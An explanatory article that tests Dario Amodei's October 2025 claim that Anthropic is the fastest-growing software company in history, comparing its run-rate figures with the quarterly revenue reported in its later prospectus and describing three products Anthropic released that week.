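# Anthropic's claim to be the fastest-growing software company in history

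## What Amodei said, and when

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company and the developer of Claude, a family of AI models that read and write text and computer code. Former researchers from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run it as chief executive and president. Claude came out in March 2023 and now powers a chatbot, an assistant for office work and a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects software with limited human direction. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use. Anthropic measures that use in tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. Its biggest expense is compute, the chips and data-centre capacity it needs to train and run the models.

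Dario Amodei was born in San Francisco in 1983, moved from physics to biology as a graduate student at Princeton, worked on AI at Baidu and Google, and then led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, according to a profile in the newsletter Big Technology. He left OpenAI in December 2020 with the group that became Anthropic. He told Kahn (2025), the AI editor of Fortune, that they had no business plan: "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money."

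### The October 2025 statement

Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that Anthropic "is the fastest-growing software company in history". As evidence, he said in the same sentence that its revenue run rate had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion over the previous nine months.

A run rate is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year on the assumption that it stays constant. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes the usual method as multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. By that method, a $7 billion run rate means that Anthropic was taking in a little under $600 million a month, not that it had earned $7 billion. Reported revenue is what a company has recognised over a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic was a private company in October 2025, and the public would not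 see its accounts for another year.

Anthropic's website dates the statement 21 October 2025, and press coverage supports that date. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) covered Amodei's rebuttal in Fortune that morning. The statement was about politics and came at the end of an acrimonious week, though Anthropic also released three products around that time.

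The quarrel began when Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, published a talk he had given at an AI conference in Berkeley. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urged AI companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the companies under it. In Sacks's version of the charge, Anthropic frightened governments into passing rules that it could easily meet and smaller rivals could not.

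Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, found the charge convenient for the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors, and judged that Clark and Amodei's worries were sincere. On 20 October Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Hoffman's praise was all anyone needed to know, and Elon Musk added "Indeed". Sacks also accused Anthropic of using states such as California to bring in "Woke AI" by the back door. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports the exchange.

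Amodei's statement appeared the next day. It did not name Sacks, but according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), a post by Sacks prompted it, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* describes it as a direct response to him. 404 Media thought Amodei was mainly trying to calm investors, who were watching a senior official attack the company in public.

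Most of the text is a point-by-point defence of Anthropic. Amodei listed the company's work for the federal government, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War. He defended its support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols, and pointed out that the law exempts any company with annual revenue under $500 million. He cited two outside studies to rebut the charge that Claude is unusually politically biased. The growth claim appears earlier, in the second paragraph, and he did not return to it. He named no company that Anthropic had overtaken, and he did not explain what he counted as software or how far back he had looked. The claim seems meant to show that a company can voice concerns about its own technology and still sell a lot of it. That doesn't make it false, but anyone who wants to check it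 has to choose a method.

### Earlier wordings

Amodei had made the claim before, in different words. In an interview with the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025), he attached a condition about size. He introduced the remark with "I've said this before", so the July version was probably not the first either. On 2 September, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion. There are two versions of that announcement, a copy from GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and one of the investors, which is credited to Anthropic (2025), and the one on Anthropic's website.

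| Date | Occasion | Wording | Growth cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | Podcast interview | "the fastest growing software company in history at the scale that it's at" | $1 billion to about $4.5 billion since the start of the year |
| 2 September 2025 | Funding announcement, GIC's copy | "the fastest-growing technology company in history" | $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months |
| September 2025 | Funding announcement, Anthropic's website | "one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history" | $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months |
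| 21 October 2025 | Statement on American AI leadership | "the fastest-growing software company in history" | $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months |

The two September texts are nearly identical, but the website version has "one of", which GIC's copy lacks. It also has "run-rate revenue" for the income from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where GIC's copy has "yearly revenue". Both changes are more cautious, and it looks as though somebody at Anthropic tightened the wording. Seven weeks later Amodei had dropped "one of" again, though he had also narrowed "technology" back to "software".

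The loss of "at the scale that it's at" matters more, because small companies can multiply their revenue many times over in a year when they start from almost nothing. A startup whose run rate climbs from $1 million to $20 million in nine months has grown twentyfold, against Anthropic's sevenfold. On percentages alone, the October wording is hard to defend. Even Anthropic's own later growth can't match 2023 in percentage terms, because it started that year from zero and reached $100 million, by the figures Amodei gave in July.

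The claim doesn't hold if growth is measured in dollars either. A company with $200 billion in annual sales that grows by only 10% adds $20 billion in a year, well over the $6 billion that Anthropic's run rate gained in nine months.

With the July condition restored, the claim makes sense. It means that no software company with revenue already running at about $1 billion a year had ever multiplied it so quickly. Amodei probably meant this in October too, since he opened with the $1 billion starting point. In a passage that Willison quotes, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news company Axios, kept the condition when he wrote in April 2026 that he could find no company in any industry that had grown its revenue "this quickly at this level". Kahn avoided the problem in December 2025 by placing Anthropic "among the fastest-growing" businesses on the planet.

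### August 2026

The argument with Sacks resumed in the summer of 2026, and Amodei again replied in writing, so August 2026 is the natural place to look for a repetition of the claim. An episode of "All In", a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, prompted the new dispute. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) described the episode on 18 August. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on the podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Baker also blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI.

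Amodei answered on X on 15 August with a long post in two parts. In the first, on regulation, he called the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands and distributing it widely a false one, and argued that Anthropic's proposals put more of the burden on leading companies than on their challengers. In the second, on trust, he wrote that people suspect companies and governments of scheming against them and that advertising will not cure that. In the passage that Willison reproduced, he accepted that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, summarised both parts for Fortune and, like Kahn, reported no boast about growth.

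The claim dates from October 2025. Kahn's newsletter also carried a separate item on Anthropic's soaring revenue, but that came from Bloomberg, not from the post. In May 2026, Amodei told Anthropic's developer conference that the company had planned to grow tenfold that year and was instead on a pace that could make it 80 times as big, according to Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*. He added that he hoped for "some more normal numbers". This remark doesn't repeat the October claim, because he was comparing Anthropic with its own plans, not with other companies.

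By August 2026 the figures in it were badly out of date. Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion in May, and Kahn relayed that Bloomberg's sources now put it at $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* dates a run rate of $65 billion or more to July. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported revenue for a completed quarter rather than a run rate. They had seen documents for prospective investors with a preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion for April to June, against $787 million in the same quarter of 2025. They also put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion, but warned that the two companies may not calculate theirs in the same way.

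Anthropic gave firmer numbers in its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before listing its shares. The prospectus is dated 26 October 2026, a year and five days after Amodei's statement. According to *阿莫迪* (2026), a profile of Amodei on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

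### The parts of the claim

"Fastest-growing" is the term that most needs a definition, which has to specify run rate or reported revenue, a starting size, and a length of time. Amodei used run rate, a starting size of $1 billion, and nine months. Another company could rank first under a different definition, and any company's growth would look impressive over a nine-month period that starts just as its sales begin to rise sharply.

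The term "software company" limits the comparison to other software companies. Under September's wording, "technology company", Anthropic would also have to outgrow makers of chips, phones and electric cars. Anthropic has a formal case for the software label, since the front page of its prospectus lists industry code 7372, for prepackaged software. But an ordinary software firm can serve one more customer at very little cost, while Anthropic has to pay for compute every time a customer uses Claude. CNA reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has exceeded its revenue over the past three years.

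Taken literally, "in history" covers every software company that has ever existed, including private ones that never published a figure. Nobody can therefore fully prove the claim, but one good counterexample would refute it. Amodei wrote in October 2025, so later growth, whether by Anthropic or another company, doesn't affect whether he was right at the time.

Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had grown this fast "while deploying AI thoughtfully and responsibly". Revenue figures cannot settle that claim. He made it somewhat more specific in the next sentence, writing that there are products Anthropic will not build and risks it will not take, even for money. Readers can compare that statement with what the company did afterward.

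## The three products released that week

Anthropic released the three products in the six days before Amodei's statement, which appeared on 21 October 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, came out on 15 October, according to its product page, *Claude 4.5 Haiku*. The other two followed on 20 October. *Claude Code on the web* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced a browser version of the company's coding agent. Claude for Life Sciences is a package for biologists and drug companies. Buntz (2025) covered its launch the same day in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, written for the trade magazine R&D World. Anthropic (2025) had scheduled a webinar about the package for the morning of 21 October.

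The three products came out so close to the growth claim that they had earned almost nothing by then, so they did not cause the growth. They do show how Anthropic charges customers. Developers pay for Haiku by the token, while the browser version of Claude Code comes with a subscription.

### Claude Haiku 4.5

Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest. Sonnet models are larger, and Opus models are larger still. A small model suits a customer who needs fast answers, as in live customer support, or has many simple requests. It can also do parts of a task for a larger model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* describes Sonnet 4.5 breaking a problem into steps and handing them to several copies of Haiku, which work on them at the same time.

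Anyone could use Haiku 4.5 for free in the Claude chatbot. Developers who built it into their own products paid $1 per million input tokens (the text they send) and $5 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). They could save up to 90% with prompt caching, which stores text they send repeatedly, and 50% by submitting requests in batches.

Anthropic promoted Haiku 4.5 mainly by comparing it with Sonnet 4, which had been a state-of-the-art model five months earlier. The company said Haiku 4.5 coded about as well at one-third of the cost and more than twice the speed. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, gives Sonnet 4's prices as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A programmer who sends 50,000 tokens of code and gets 10,000 back would pay 30 cents with Sonnet 4 and 10 cents with Haiku 4.5.

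For customers already using a Haiku model, however, the new one cost more. Willison noted that Haiku 3.5 cost $0.80 and $4, and the original Claude 3 Haiku $0.25 and $1.25. Both older models stayed on sale at those prices.

The claim about coding is harder to settle. Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. A Princeton University results page, *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)*, lists a score of 44% on a smaller version of the test, in a run that cost $65.31. Princeton used a general-purpose agent and a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't refute Anthropic's, though it shows how much a result depends on the software around the model. No model in Princeton's comparison scored higher on that test for less money. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis,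 Haiku 4.5 scored 23.5%, and other models gave better value.

Haiku 4.5 now has a much cheaper successor. Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. The new model has two price levels, which Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* sets out by the length of the prompt, meaning the text that the customer sends:

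| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 50,000 tokens in, 10,000 out | 150,000 tokens in, 10,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | $3 / $15 | 30 cents | 60 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens; $0.50 / $2.50 above that | 1 cent | 10 cents |

In its launch post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Its Fastest Model, At 75% Lower Cost* (2026), Anthropic put the average saving over Haiku 4.5 at around 75%. No single job in the table gets cheaper by that amount. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, the price fell by 90% for short prompts, which made up about 90% of requests to the old model, and by 50% for long ones. A simple average over requests would therefore be 86%. Anthropic's figure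 is lower partly because the new model splits text into slightly more tokens, and probably also because long prompts, though few, account for a large part of customers' bills.

Haiku 5.5 is also far more capable than Haiku 4.5. On Anthropic's tests, it scored 72.4% at operating a computer, up from 15.7%, and 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command window, up from zero. Users can now trade quality against cost by setting how much effort the model puts into a task. Anthropic still recommends its larger models for complex coding.

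### Claude Code on the web

Before this release, a programmer normally started Claude Code on their own computer from a terminal, a window for typed commands. The browser version runs on Anthropic's machines, so the programmer can close the laptop and come back later.

The first step is to connect Claude to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share repositories, each containing a project's code and the history of changes to it. According to Anthropic's quickstart guide, this connection is enough for Claude to work on any public repository. A private repository also requires Anthropic's GitHub app to be installed on the account that owns it, and at a company, the installation may need an owner's approval.

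The programmer then picks a repository, describes the task and decides how much freedom to give Claude. In plan mode, Claude proposes an approach and waits for approval before it edits any files. In another mode, it edits them without asking. In automatic mode, a separate program called a classifier reviews Claude's actions in the programmer's place and sorts them into allowed and not allowed.

Claude next copies the repository onto a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the programmer's own. By default, this machine can reach only an approved list of internet addresses, including the common registries from which programmers download standard components. The programmer's GitHub credentials never enter the machine, so hostile code that took over a session could not steal them there. Anthropic keeps them encrypted on its own servers, where a go-between program adds them to each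 request the machine makes to GitHub.

Inside the machine, Claude edits the code, runs the project's tests and checks the results. Each task has its own session and its own branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main code untouched. A programmer with five unrelated bugs can start five sessions at once.

When Claude reaches a stopping point, it uploads the branch to GitHub. The programmer looks through a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and can comment on particular lines and send Claude back to work. If the result looks right, the programmer clicks a button to create a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the changes into the main code. A person usually reviews that proposal and accepts or rejects it.

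Anthropic launched the service as a research preview for subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. The company charges nothing extra for the virtual machine, and sessions count towards the same usage limits as a subscriber's other Claude use. The product therefore brings in money only if people subscribe, stay subscribed or move to a larger plan because of it.

Willison (2025), in *Claude Code for web*, called the product Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's Codex Cloud and Google's Jules and found it very similar to both. He tried it over the weekend before the launch and reported "some very promising results". This is a useful outside view, but it comes from one experienced programmer with a few days' access.

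Anthropic has since renamed the product cloud sessions. On 23 September 2026 it announced that the service was out of preview for Pro, Max and Team subscribers and some Enterprise users. Programmers can now also start a session from the terminal or move one to their own computer to finish it. Companies can run sessions on their own machines. Claude can watch a pull request and upload a correction when an automatic check fails. But organisations that have Anthropic retain none of their data, or that use its settings for the US health-privacy law HIPAA, can't use cloud sessions. That probably excludes some of the hospitals and drug companies that Anthropic was courting with its other launch that day.

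### Claude for Life Sciences

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025) described the product as a customised version of the company's most powerful model. According to the more modest description in the launch post, Anthropic took Sonnet 4.5, which its customers could already use, and added connections to scientific software, a library of prompts and help from its specialists.

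The connections are the most practical part. One links Claude to Benchling, where laboratories keep their notebooks and experimental records, so a scientist can ask a question and get an answer with links to the original experiment. Others give it access to PubMed, a database of millions of biomedical papers, and to peer-reviewed work from the publisher Wiley. Claude can also use BioRender's library of scientific illustrations, data that researchers share through Synapse.org, and tools from 10x Genomics for studying individual cells. Anthropic also added "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular procedures. The first checks the quality of data on gene activity in single cells and filters out bad readings.

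As evidence of Sonnet 4.5's ability, Anthropic cited Protocol QA, a test of how well a model understands laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. The model scored 0.83, against 0.79 for a human baseline and 0.74 for Sonnet 4. McKay pointed out in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration* that the company did not detail how it ran the test. The lead over the human baseline is small, and answering questions about a protocol is much easier than getting an experiment to work. The test also measured Sonnet 4.5 itself, so the score is little evidence of what the new package added.

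Anthropic named four drug companies as customers: Novo Nordisk, Sanofi, AbbVie and Genmab. According to the announcement, Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut clinical study documentation from more than 10 weeks to 10 minutes, and Sanofi reported that most of its employees used Claude every day. Both claims come from satisfied customers and appeared in Anthropic's launch material. Both companies were using Claude before the launch, so any revenue from them was already part of Anthropic's total. The larger hope is that AI will find new medicines, but HotNews.ro's *Un mare jucător din AI își adaptează chatbotul pentru a-l face util*, a summary of a Financial Times report, noted that no regulator had yet approved a drug discovered by AI and that many candidates had failed in clinical trials.

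Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (30 June 2026) introduced the main extension, an app that gathers the databases, software and computing power a researcher needs into one place. A coordinating agent takes the question, draws on more than 60 ready-made skills and connections, and can pass work to specialist agents. Another agent checks citations and calculations. Each figure comes with the code that produced it and a record of the conversation, so a colleague can reproduce it. The app runs on the laboratory's own computers and sends Claude only the material needed for each step.

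Claude Science comes with the paid Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans, and Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) still listed it as a beta in August. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches 'Claude Science' to expand enterprise business and pharma revenue* (2026) cautioned that the app uses Anthropic's general models, not one built for biology, and can still produce wrong analyses or invented citations.

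Most of the reports of success come through Anthropic. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said that Claude Science had cut the time for some genetic analyses of brain tumours by about 90%. His group validated the results independently, which makes his the best supported of the launch examples. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, has used the app to produce about 10 long literature reviews, each of which might once have taken his team two years. His team is still working with specialists to improve the agents that check the reviews.

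Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) followed on 27 October and describes work by six partners, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development* summarises the results. At the biotechnology company Enveda, a system built on Claude reviewed 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents in under three hours, a task that had taken people more than 25. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more. At Divergence Labs, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month for a possible food allergy treatment, and early tests identified a couple of dozen with the intended effects. Anthropic stressed that nearly all of this work comes before any human trials.

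Customers provide better evidence of demand. Bristol Myers Squibb announced in May 2026 that it would give Claude to more than 30,000 employees, as Fierce Biotech's *BMS taps Anthropic’s Claude for enterprise-wide AI adoption* reported. A company of that size doesn't announce such a rollout lightly, but the announcement reflects its expectations more than results. It also doesn't show how much Anthropic earns from the deal, since BioSpace's *Lilly, BMS, Incyte strike deals to keep biopharma’s AI integration rolling* notes that the company did not disclose the financial terms.

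Most of the sums made public are ones Anthropic has spent or offered, rather than earned. It paid $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology startup, and offered up to 50 research projects as much as $30,000 each in credits for Claude Science. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* offers 10,000 scientists free access to start with. The company is also developing its own drugs, beginning with neglected diseases, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026). Income from any drug that reached the market would be hard to describe as software revenue. Anthropic expects the first human trial of a drug from Mithril Medicine, which it has bought, in late 2028 at the earliest.

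### Shares of revenue

The available revenue breakdowns are too coarse to show any of the three products' shares. VentureBeat's coverage of the Haiku 4.5 launch put Claude Code's run rate at nearly $1 billion, about a seventh of Anthropic's total. That figure covers all of Claude Code and predates the browser version. Morningstar reports that Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, roughly 18% of the $14 billion total given in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Neither source reports browser sessions separately.

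The other breakdown is by type of billing. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a confidential draft of the prospectus, reports that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue was usage-based and $789 million, about 17% of the total, came from subscriptions. Developers' payments for Haiku are usage-based. Claude Code on the web falls mainly under subscriptions, which also cover everything else that subscribers get. Drug companies' payments could be of either type.

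VentureBeat's article on the Haiku launch reported, from what Anthropic had told Reuters, that the run rate was approaching $7 billion. So the number Amodei used on 21 October was public before two of the products existed and before the third, Haiku 4.5, could have earned a noticeable amount. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for six days by then, and at 10 cents for the sample job above, customers would have had to run more than 800 million such jobs in a month for it to add $1 billion to the run rate.

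## Choosing a measure: run rate or reported revenue

The prospectus and its amendments give enough reported revenue to work out every quarter since the end of 2024, so anyone can now check the run rates in Amodei's claim. Anthropic's revenue in the four quarters that ended just before his statement was $2.74 billion, well under half of the $7 billion run rate. Both figures can be right, because a run rate scales the latest month up to a full year instead of adding up the past year's revenue.

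### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

Instead of multiplying one month's total revenue by 12, Anthropic splits its revenue in two first. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews described the method in May 2026, citing an unnamed source, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. Anthropic set out the same method in its prospectus:

Run rate = 13 × (usage fees from the last 28 days) + 12 × (one month's subscription fees)

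Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly a year. Anthropic probably chose 28 days because every such period contains four weekends, when businesses are likely to use Claude less, while the number of weekend days in a calendar month varies.

Suppose that customers who pay by use spent $450 million in 28 days and subscribers paid $96 million in a month. Over a year, the first amount comes to $5.85 billion and the second to $1.15 billion, for a run rate of $7 billion. These amounts are invented, but the split between usage and subscriptions is close to the one in Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Anthropic may have used a somewhat different formula in October 2025, since the descriptions of this one date from 2026.

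Fast-growing companies like to quote run rates because their latest month is usually their biggest. Anthropic's reported revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, while its run rate at the end of that year was $9 billion. When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it gave a run rate of $14 billion, about three times its 2025 revenue.

A run rate is useful to investors as well as flattering to a fast-growing company. Somebody buying a stake in Anthropic in February 2026 wanted to know how much it was selling then, and the 2025 total includes January, when the company was a small fraction of that size. A run rate is also quicker to produce, because a company can calculate it from its billing records without waiting for the quarter's accounts.

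Anthropic applied the same method to its customers. In the February announcement, it said that more than 500 of them were spending over $1 million "on an annualized basis". A customer could qualify by spending about $77,000 in 28 days. The prospectus counts the revenue from each customer over the previous 12 months, which is a tougher test for customers whose spending is growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers were at $1 million or above by that measure on 30 September 2026. Because the two counts use different measures, subtracting the first from the second doesn't show how many large customers Anthropic gained.

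### When a run rate misleads

An unusual month can badly distort a run rate. In May 2026 Willison relayed an anonymous item from Axios, in which an AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. If all of that spending fell within 28 days, Anthropic's formula would count it as $6.5 billion of run rate, or about 14% of the $47 billion the company reported that month. The same bill would make up only about 4% of reported revenue for the quarter. In October 2025, a bill of that size would have nearly doubled Anthropic's run rate. The story is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but an unusual month from any large customer would distort the run rate in the same way.

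Run rate suits subscriptions better than usage-based sales. A subscriber who paid in May will probably pay in June, so multiplying by 12 is a reasonable guess. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have not committed to future purchases. According to a company profile by InterCapital, its largest sales channel lets developers and businesses pay for each token with no minimum commitment. Multiplying these customers' last 28 days of spending by 13 therefore assumes 12 more periods of identical use that they have not agreed to buy.

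A run rate also assumes that prices stay the same, so one calculated the day before a price cut values a whole year's use at the old price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Anthropic acknowledges much of this in the amendment it filed on 10 November 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) lists the company's cautions: its run rate does not replace revenue under US accounting rules and is not a forecast, no outsider has verified it, and holidays can affect it. It can also include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. In the original prospectus, Anthropic estimated that such customers had brought in 5%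 to 7% of its revenue that year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

### Annualised growth and doubling time

Amodei gave growth over nine months, an awkward period to compare with anything else. Two formulas put growth over different periods on the same footing. If revenue becomes G times as large in m months, then:

Annualised growth = G^(12/m)

Doubling time in months = m × ln 2 / ln G

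The sign ^ means "to the power of", and ln is the natural logarithm. For Amodei's figures, G is 7 and m is 9. Seven to the power of 12/9 is 13.4, so at that pace the run rate would become about 13 times as large in a year. The doubling time is 9 × 0.693 / 1.946, or 3.2 months, and the monthly growth rate is about 24%.

These formulas assume compounding, in which each month's growth builds on the last. Anthropic's run rate rose by $6 billion in nine months. If it kept adding the same number of dollars each month, it would rise by $8 billion in a year, from $1 billion to $9 billion, which is ninefold growth. Compounding usually describes a young company better, but it gives a higher projection, and here that projection was too high. The run rate ended 2025 at $9 billion, so it grew about ninefold over the full year, and the 13-fold figure describes only the pace up to October.

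The growth rate is also sensitive to the length of the period. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* puts the run rate at nearly $1 billion in December 2024, and its *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* reports that in mid-October 2025 Anthropic was on track to reach $7 billion that month. If the rise took ten months instead of nine, annualised growth falls from 13.4-fold to 10.3-fold, and the doubling time lengthens to 3.6 months. Amodei's "nine months" was a fair rounding, but the "about 13-fold" figure depends heavily on it.

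### What the accounts show

The table compares each quarter's reported revenue with the run rate that Anthropic or the press gave nearest the end of that quarter. The fourth column shows quarterly revenue multiplied by four, which puts it on the same yearly scale as a run rate.

| Quarter | Reported revenue | Compared with previous quarter | Four times the quarter | Run rate given near the quarter's end |
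|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | $197 million | | $0.79 billion | nearly $1 billion (December) |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | $376 million | 1.9-fold | $1.50 billion | $2 billion (end of March) |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $787 million | 2.1-fold | $3.15 billion | $4 billion (July) |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8-fold | $5.53 billion | $7 billion (October) |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | $2.04 billion | 1.5-fold | $8.16 billion | $9 billion (end of December) |
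| Jan–Mar 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.3-fold | $18.9 billion | over $30 billion (April) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4-fold | $46.2 billion | $65 billion or more (July) |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5-fold | $67.8 billion | about $71 billion (30 September) |

Some of the quarterly figures have to be worked out by subtraction. The first, $197 million for the last quarter of 2024, comes from *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter's reading of the prospectus. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that its revenue for July to September 2026 was 86 times its revenue for the last quarter of 2024. Multiplying $197 million by 86 gives $16.94 billion, close to the $16.96 billion the company later filed.

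The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* gives revenue of $1.163 billion for the first half of 2025 and $787 million for the second quarter, which leaves $376 million for the first. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $1.382 billion for the third quarter and $2.545 billion for the first nine months, which matches the sum of the three quarters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives $4.585 billion for the full year, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter.

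Anthropic's revenue per employee gives a rough check on that last figure. According to Financial Express, the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and put its revenue per employee over the previous 12 months at more than $6.6 million. With $2.04 billion for the last quarter of 2025, revenue for those 12 months comes to $35.3 billion, or $6.66 million per employee. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) directly reports revenue of $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

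Amodei's two run-rate figures are consistent with the company's quarterly revenue. When a company grows steadily, four times a quarter's revenue roughly matches its run rate in the middle of that quarter, so a run rate from around the boundary between two quarters should lie between their annualized revenues. The $1 billion at the start of 2025 lies between $0.79 billion and $1.50 billion, and the $7 billion of October 2025 lies between $5.53 billion and $8.16 billion.

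Those ranges are wide enough that an October run rate of $6 billion or $8 billion would also have fit. If we assume that revenue grew smoothly from the middle of one quarter to the middle of the next, we get a run rate of about $0.99 billion for the 28 days to the end of December 2024 and about $6.9 billion for the 28 days to 21 October 2025. Revenue never grows perfectly smoothly, so the second decimal place isn't reliable, but there is no sign that Amodei inflated either of his figures.

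Anthropic's reported revenue also shows sevenfold growth in nine months, without relying on run rates. It rose from $197 million in the last quarter of 2024 to $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which is 7.0 times as much.

The choice of quarters makes the company's growth look slightly faster. From the first quarter of 2025 to the fourth, also nine months, revenue grew 5.4-fold, which annualises to between nine- and tenfold. But Amodei couldn't have used the fourth-quarter figure, because the quarter had barely begun when he wrote. These checks also accept Anthropic's accounting for sales through cloud providers.

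In every row of the table, the run rate is higher than four times the quarter's revenue because sales were growing. A quarter's revenue averages three months, while a run rate from the end of the quarter reflects only the last month, when sales were highest. If sales stopped growing, the two measures would soon agree. The gap was widest in early 2026, when sales were rising fastest, though the April figure also comes from slightly after the quarter closed. By September 2026, after growth had slowed, the run rate was only about 5% higher.

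This gap can look like a contradiction in news reports. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported both a run rate above $65 billion and second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, but four times $11.5 billion is only $46 billion. The $19 billion difference arose because sales kept climbing through the quarter and into July.

Anthropic's claim about its longer-term growth also depends on the measure. In the February 2026 announcement, it wrote that its run rate had grown "over 10x annually" in each of the past three years. Reported revenue grew 9.4-fold from 2023 to 2024, from $41 million to $386 million, and 11.9-fold the next year, to $4.585 billion. The two measures cover different months, so the 9.4-fold figure doesn't disprove the statement, but the same statement about calendar-year revenue would be false.

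### The "80x" remark

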